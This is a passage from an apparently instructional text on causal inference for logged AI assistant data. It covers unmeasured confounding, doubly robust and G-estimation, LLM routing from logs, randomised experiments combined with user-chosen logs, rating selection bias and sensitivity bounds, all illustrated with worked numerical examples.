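The model's action is $A=g(H,\varepsilon)$, where $H$ is the history and $\varepsilon$ comes from a random number generator. For a given $H$, only $\varepsilon$ can change the action, and $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the difficulty of the task. A user's impatience may lower the rating, but it can affect the action only if it shows in the prompt, which is in the log. The same holds at every turn of a conversation if the log keeps all earlier turns.

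The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each premise can be false. They can be true when one assistant decides by itself whether to call a tool and everything it reads is recorded. No clinical record meets these conditions.

AI logs can be confounded when a person chooses which model to use. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of readers who like concise summaries. These readers may choose a model known for brevity and also rate its summaries more highly. In coding, the difficulty of the repository may affect both which assistant a developer picks and whether its patch works. Doctors' treatment choices can be confounded in the same way.

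A router is a program, so its choices are as free of unmeasured confounding as an assistant's if the log contains everything it used. A log with only the prompt is not enough if the router also used the customer's subscription or the server load. Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to correct for a router's choices.

Human overrides are harder to notice. Suppose a user blocks a tool call because the file it would read is out of date. The log then shows a task without a call, but not that the file was out of date, which also affects whether the task succeeds. The developer can solve this by logging the assistant's proposal separately and treating the proposal as the action. The developer can then estimate the value of proposing more calls, as long as the kinds of users and how they approve or block calls stay the same.

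The second premise fails when the log contains the conversation but not the model's full input. An assistant may have a stored note that a user is a beginner, or a company may have added hidden instructions. Either can change how often the assistant calls its tool, and beginners or that company's customers may also bring harder tasks. A model update can cause the same problem if the new version calls the tool more often and is better at the tasks. Developers can prevent this by storing the exact input, including memory and retrieved documents, and the model version.

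### Deleting difficulty from the log

Suppose the tool log has lost its difficulty labels and nothing else in it indicates difficulty. The constant behaviour model, 0.7, and the constant outcome model, 0.707, were wrong when the analyst could have included difficulty, but they are now correct for the variables in the log. The doubly robust estimate for always calling the tool is still 0.707, although the true value is 0.75.

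To see what is missing, split the true value between the tasks with a logged call and those without one:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1)]=0.7\times0.707+0.3\times0.85=0.75.$$

The 0.85 is the success rate the tool would have had on the 600 mostly easy tasks where the assistant did not call it. All the estimators replace this with 0.707, the rate on tasks with a call. Double robustness guarantees that the estimate converges to the average logged outcome after adjustment for $H$. That average equals the value only if there is no unmeasured confounding. G-estimation needs the same condition and gives an effect of −0.01 instead of 0.20.

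Adjusting for a variable related to difficulty would help a little. Adjusting for the prompt lengths from the earlier example gives 0.722 for always calling and 0.677 for never calling, an estimated gain of 0.045. An AI log often contains the full prompt, from which an analyst may be able to judge difficulty much better than from length alone, whereas a doctor's unrecorded impression leaves no text to examine.

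### A router trained on simulated logs

Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, use doubly robust estimates to train a router from logs that contain only one model's answer to each query. They assume overlap and no unmeasured confounding given the query's recorded features, and that the model assigned to one query does not affect another query's outcome.

For each query, they estimate every model's value, which is its accuracy minus a penalty for its cost. They train the router to minimise regret, the value lost by not picking the model with the highest estimate, whereas a simpler router would predict each value and pick the highest. The router assigns a probability to each model, and the loss uses the average value under these probabilities, which makes ordinary neural-network training possible.

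The tests used two datasets, RouterBench, which has answers from 11 models to each query, and SPROUT, which has answers from 13. Tsiourvas and colleagues created logs by keeping one answer per query, and used the full data to score the routers. The table shows utility on SPROUT, on a scale where 100 means perfect accuracy at no cost.

| Method | No cost penalty | Cost penalty of 500 |
|---|---|---|
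| Separate predictions, no adjustment | 66.9 | 54.1 |
| Outcome model for each LLM | 83.3 | 63.2 |
| Doubly robust estimates, then pick the highest | 83.5 | 63.6 |
| Doubly robust estimates, trained on regret | 85.0 | 65.5 |
| Trained on all models' answers | 86.0 | 67.0 |

Tsiourvas and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first row to ignoring selection bias. But the outcome models in the second row use no behaviour model, and the doubly robust correction improved on them by at most about half a point at any of the 11 cost penalties. Training on regret added another 0.9 to 2.7 points.

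The simulated logs also violate the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. The simulation kept each model's answer with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{accuracy}}$, using the model's accuracy on that query. If answers are simply right or wrong, a right answer is about 2.7 times as likely to be logged as a wrong one. A model that answers 60% of some kind of query correctly will then be correct in about 80% of its logged answers, and a model that answers 80% correctly will be correct in about 92%. Adjusting for the query's features cannot remove this bias.

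The two models still rank in the same order, which may help explain why the routers still work well, but the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to about 11. The size of the gap matters when a router has to decide whether the better model is worth its price. Overlap was unusually good because this rule gives each of the 13 models a 3% to 18% chance of being chosen on every query, whereas a real router may almost never send an easy query to an expensive model.

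### Randomising a few decisions

A developer can often decide a small share of cases by coin flip, which a hospital cannot easily do. Suppose the assistant handles 40,000 tasks like those in the tool log, and for 5% of them a coin flip determines whether it calls the tool. Comparing the two groups of 1,000 tasks estimates the gain of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.021, even if nobody recorded difficulty. The randomised tasks succeed 65% of the time instead of 71%, so about 120 fewer tasks succeed because of the experiment. The log has to mark which decisions were random, and a forced call must work like one the assistant chose.

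Jin and Syrgkanis compare language models by combining such an experiment with a large log in which users chose their own models, and with fresh outputs from running each model on stored prompts. The fresh outputs show what each model would write, but not what users would think of it.

The log cannot reliably supply the missing judgements. Suppose half of all readers prefer brevity and rate one model's short summary at 0.6 and another's long one at 0.2. The other half rate them at 0.7 and 0.8. The short summary is better on average, at 0.65 against 0.50. But if 80% of each group choose the model whose summary they prefer, the logged averages are 0.62 for the short summary and 0.68 for the long one. Adjusting for the text of the summaries doesn't help, because different people rated each one.

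In the experiment, each text gets a fair sample of readers. Let $r^*(x,m)$ be the average rating in the experiment for output $m$ on prompt $x$. The main theorem states that the value of model $a$ on that prompt is

$$q(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(\cdot\mid x,a)}\big[r^*(x,M)\big],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the re-run outputs. Averaging over prompts then gives the model's overall value. The theorem needs five assumptions:

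1. The experiment assigns models at random.
2. Re-runs produce the same distribution of outputs as real use, and the experiment covers the kinds of output they produce.
3. For the same prompt, output and hidden traits of the user, ratings follow the same pattern in the log, the experiment and later use.
4. Once the prompt and the model are fixed, the user's hidden traits do not affect the output.
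5. The prompts in the experiment represent the population of interest.

Random assignment makes the user's hidden traits independent of the model, and the fourth assumption then makes them independent of the output. The average rating from people who rated an output in the experiment therefore applies to everyone with that prompt, because the raters are typical of that group. The re-runs show how often each model would produce each output.

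The theorem also requires that the choice of model affect the rating only through the output, so it does not apply when users rate a model higher for its famous name or faster reply. The fourth assumption limits the theorem to single answers without memory, because in a longer session a user's hidden traits shape the follow-up questions and, through them, the model's later outputs.

The theorem does not use the log, which only makes the estimates more precise. The theorem applies only to models that took part in the experiment, and for those models the experiment's plain average ratings would also be unbiased. With 20 models and 200 ratings, each model has only about ten ratings of its own. The re-runs help because a rating of one model's text also informs predictions for similar texts by other models.

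### What the benchmarks found

Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of predicting ratings. Some use only the log, some use only the experiment, and others combine the two. The first benchmark has 48 news articles, each summarised by 20 systems. An AI judge scored the summaries on faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four simulated types of user weight these qualities differently. In the simulated log, the user's type is hidden and influences which system is chosen.

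The task was to recommend the best system for each new article. A method that pools the log and the experiment, and chooses how much weight to give each by testing predictions on the experiment, had the best average rank over 48 settings, 2.04 out of six. The log-only method averaged 2.83 and the experiment-only method 2.90. With 2,000 logged and 20 experimental ratings, the average loss from a wrong recommendation was 0.0128 for the log-only method and 0.0170 for the experiment-only method. Part of that difference is probably noise, because the experiment-only method's loss was 0.0140 in the runs with 20,000 logged ratings, even though it doesn't use the log.

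On the second benchmark, which uses software patches from SWE-bench Verified, the best method depended on how success was scored. Learning features from the log but fitting the ratings on the experiment worked best when the score mostly reflected the size and focus of a patch. Methods that used the logged outcomes did better when the score mostly reflected whether the patch fixed the bug.

Jin and Syrgkanis also tested a doubly robust correction for each system's average value in the summary benchmark. It adds the weighted prediction errors from the experiment, where each system has a known probability of 1/20. Unlike a correction based on the log, it can remove confounding bias. The table shows root-mean-square errors with 20,000 logged ratings. The first two columns average over experiments with 100, 200 and 800 ratings.

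| Source of the predictions | Without correction | With correction | Without, 800 ratings | With, 800 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| Log and experiment pooled | 0.048 | 0.054 | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| Log features, experimental ratings | 0.020 | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Experiment only | 0.084 | 0.161 | 0.060 | 0.080 |

The correction helps when the predictions have a stable bias from the log, but it hurts when they already come from the experiment. In that case there is little confounding bias left to remove, and each rating that contributes to the correction has a weight of 20. With 100 ratings, only about five contribute for each system.

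In a separate simulation with known true values, the correction increased the average error of all four methods tested. But with strong self-selection, a deliberately poor prediction model and 3,200 experimental ratings, it reduced the error from 0.066 to 0.015. All the logs and experiments in these tests are simulated, so the results do not show how strong confounding is in real use.

### Ratings from some of the users

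Even a perfectly randomised assistant has a second selection problem if only some users rate its answers. Frauen and colleagues point out that annotators may skip difficult or long examples, which distorts rankings. As in the health-coach study, the analyst can divide the doubly robust correction by a rating model's estimate $\hat g(H,A)$ of the chance of a rating. With $R=1$ for a rated answer, the correction becomes

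$$\frac{\pi(A\mid H)}{\hat b(A\mid H)}\cdot\frac{R}{\hat g(H,A)}\,\big(Y-\hat m(H,A)\big).$$

This works if the decision to rate depends only on things in the log, such as the task's difficulty. It fails if satisfaction itself affects whether users rate. Suppose the outcome in the tool log comes from user ratings, and users rate 20% of successes but 40% of failures. Of 100 easy tasks with a call, the 90 successes produce 18 ratings and the 10 failures produce 4. The success rate among rated tasks is therefore 18/22 = 0.82 instead of 0.90. On hard tasks it is 0.43 instead of 0.60, so the value of always calling appears to be 0.62 instead of 0.75.

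Both the behaviour model and the rating model can be exactly right here. For easy tasks with a call, the chance of a rating really is 22%. The error arises because the raters differ from the other users in a way the log does not record. Asking a random sample of users for a rating would help if nearly all of them answered. For some tasks, a program can check the result instead.

### How wrong could the estimate be?

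If the developer cannot randomise anything, sensitivity analysis gives a range for the value instead of a single number. The analyst assumes a limit on how strongly a hidden variable could affect the choice of action. In the marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, the odds of an action given both the recorded history and the hidden variable differ from the odds given the recorded history alone by at most a factor of $\Lambda$.

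When difficulty is missing from the tool log, the unknown quantity is the success rate the tool would have had on the 600 tasks where it wasn't called. Logged calls failed 29.3% of the time. If $\Lambda=2$, the success and failure rates on those 600 tasks must each be within a factor of 2 of the logged rates. The failure rate is then between 14.6% and 58.6%, so the value of always calling is between 0.619 and 0.751. The same calculation gives the other ranges.

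| $\Lambda$ | Always call | Never call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.717 |
| 1.5 | 0.663 to 0.736 | 0.618 to 0.783 |
| 2 | 0.619 to 0.751 | 0.518 to 0.816 |
| 3.86 | 0.550 to 0.772 | 0.345 to 0.864 |

The true values, 0.75 and 0.55, are both inside the ranges for $\Lambda=2$. The actual factor for difficulty is 3.86, because the odds of a call are 9 on hard tasks and 2.33 overall. The ranges include the true values at a smaller $\Lambda$ than this because they allow for a hidden variable that predicts success as well as possible, and difficulty predicts it less well. At $\Lambda=2$, the gain from the tool could be from −0.20 to 0.23, so we cannot tell from the log whether the tool helps.

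The log does not determine $\Lambda$ either. According to *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), decision-makers choose it from their prior beliefs or calibrate it against bounds from another method. Recorded variables can also offer a rough guide. In the tool log, knowing the prompt length changes the odds of a call by a factor of up to 1.95, so an analyst who expects hidden variables to matter about as much would use roughly 2. That value would be too low to account for difficulty. Frauen and colleagues note that researchers have not yet worked out how to adapt sensitivity analysis to LLM evaluation.

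*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that when there are several decisions, the limit applies at each one. Ten decisions with a factor of 1.5 each could change a session's weight by a factor of up to $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so the range can quickly become too wide to use. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting an evaluation with a wide range until new data resolve the confounding.

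### Comparing changes instead of levels

G-estimation can tolerate some hidden confounding if the log records the outcome repeatedly for the same users. Suppose some users switch on a tool in March. Their success rate rises from 0.50 in February to 0.65 in April, while other users' rate rises from 0.70 to 0.75. The tool's users still do worse in April, probably because they have harder tasks, but they improved by 0.15 and the others by only 0.05. This suggests that the tool added 0.10 to its users' success rate.

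This calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have improved equally without the tool. Hidden differences between the groups do no harm if they affect the level of success but not its change. Shahn, Dukes and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Nested Mean Models Under Parallel Trends Assumptions*, show how to use this assumption for G-estimation, including for sequences of decisions. For one decision with a constant effect $\psi$, the estimating equation becomes

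$$\sum_i\big(A_i-\hat b(H_i)\big)\big(Y_i^{\text{after}}-\psi A_i-Y_i^{\text{before}}-\hat\nu(H_i)\big)=0.$$

A model $\hat\nu$ of the expected change without the tool replaces the treatment-free model. If parallel trends hold and the blip has the right form, only one of $\hat b$ and $\hat\nu$ has to be right at each decision. The method estimates the tool's effect on users who switched it on, which may differ from its effect on everyone else.

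Shahn and colleagues applied the method to county data and estimated that expanding Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, reduced the uninsured share of the population more where unemployment was higher. An AI log could contain similar repeated measurements of users, companies and code repositories, but not of single anonymous conversations.

The analyst cannot adjust for the most recent outcome, because parallel trends would then imply no unmeasured confounding. This is a serious restriction when people act on recent results. If users switched the tool on after an unusually bad February and would have recovered by 0.10 anyway, the tool's true effect is 0.05. For such cases, Shahn and colleagues provide a sensitivity analysis in which the analyst specifies how far the trends might differ and subtracts the difference.

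Finding the best rule requires still stronger assumptions. Trends must be parallel under every possible rule, and the hidden variables must not change the action's effect. The tool log that omits task difficulty violates the second assumption, because the tool adds 0.10 on easy tasks and 0.30 on hard ones.
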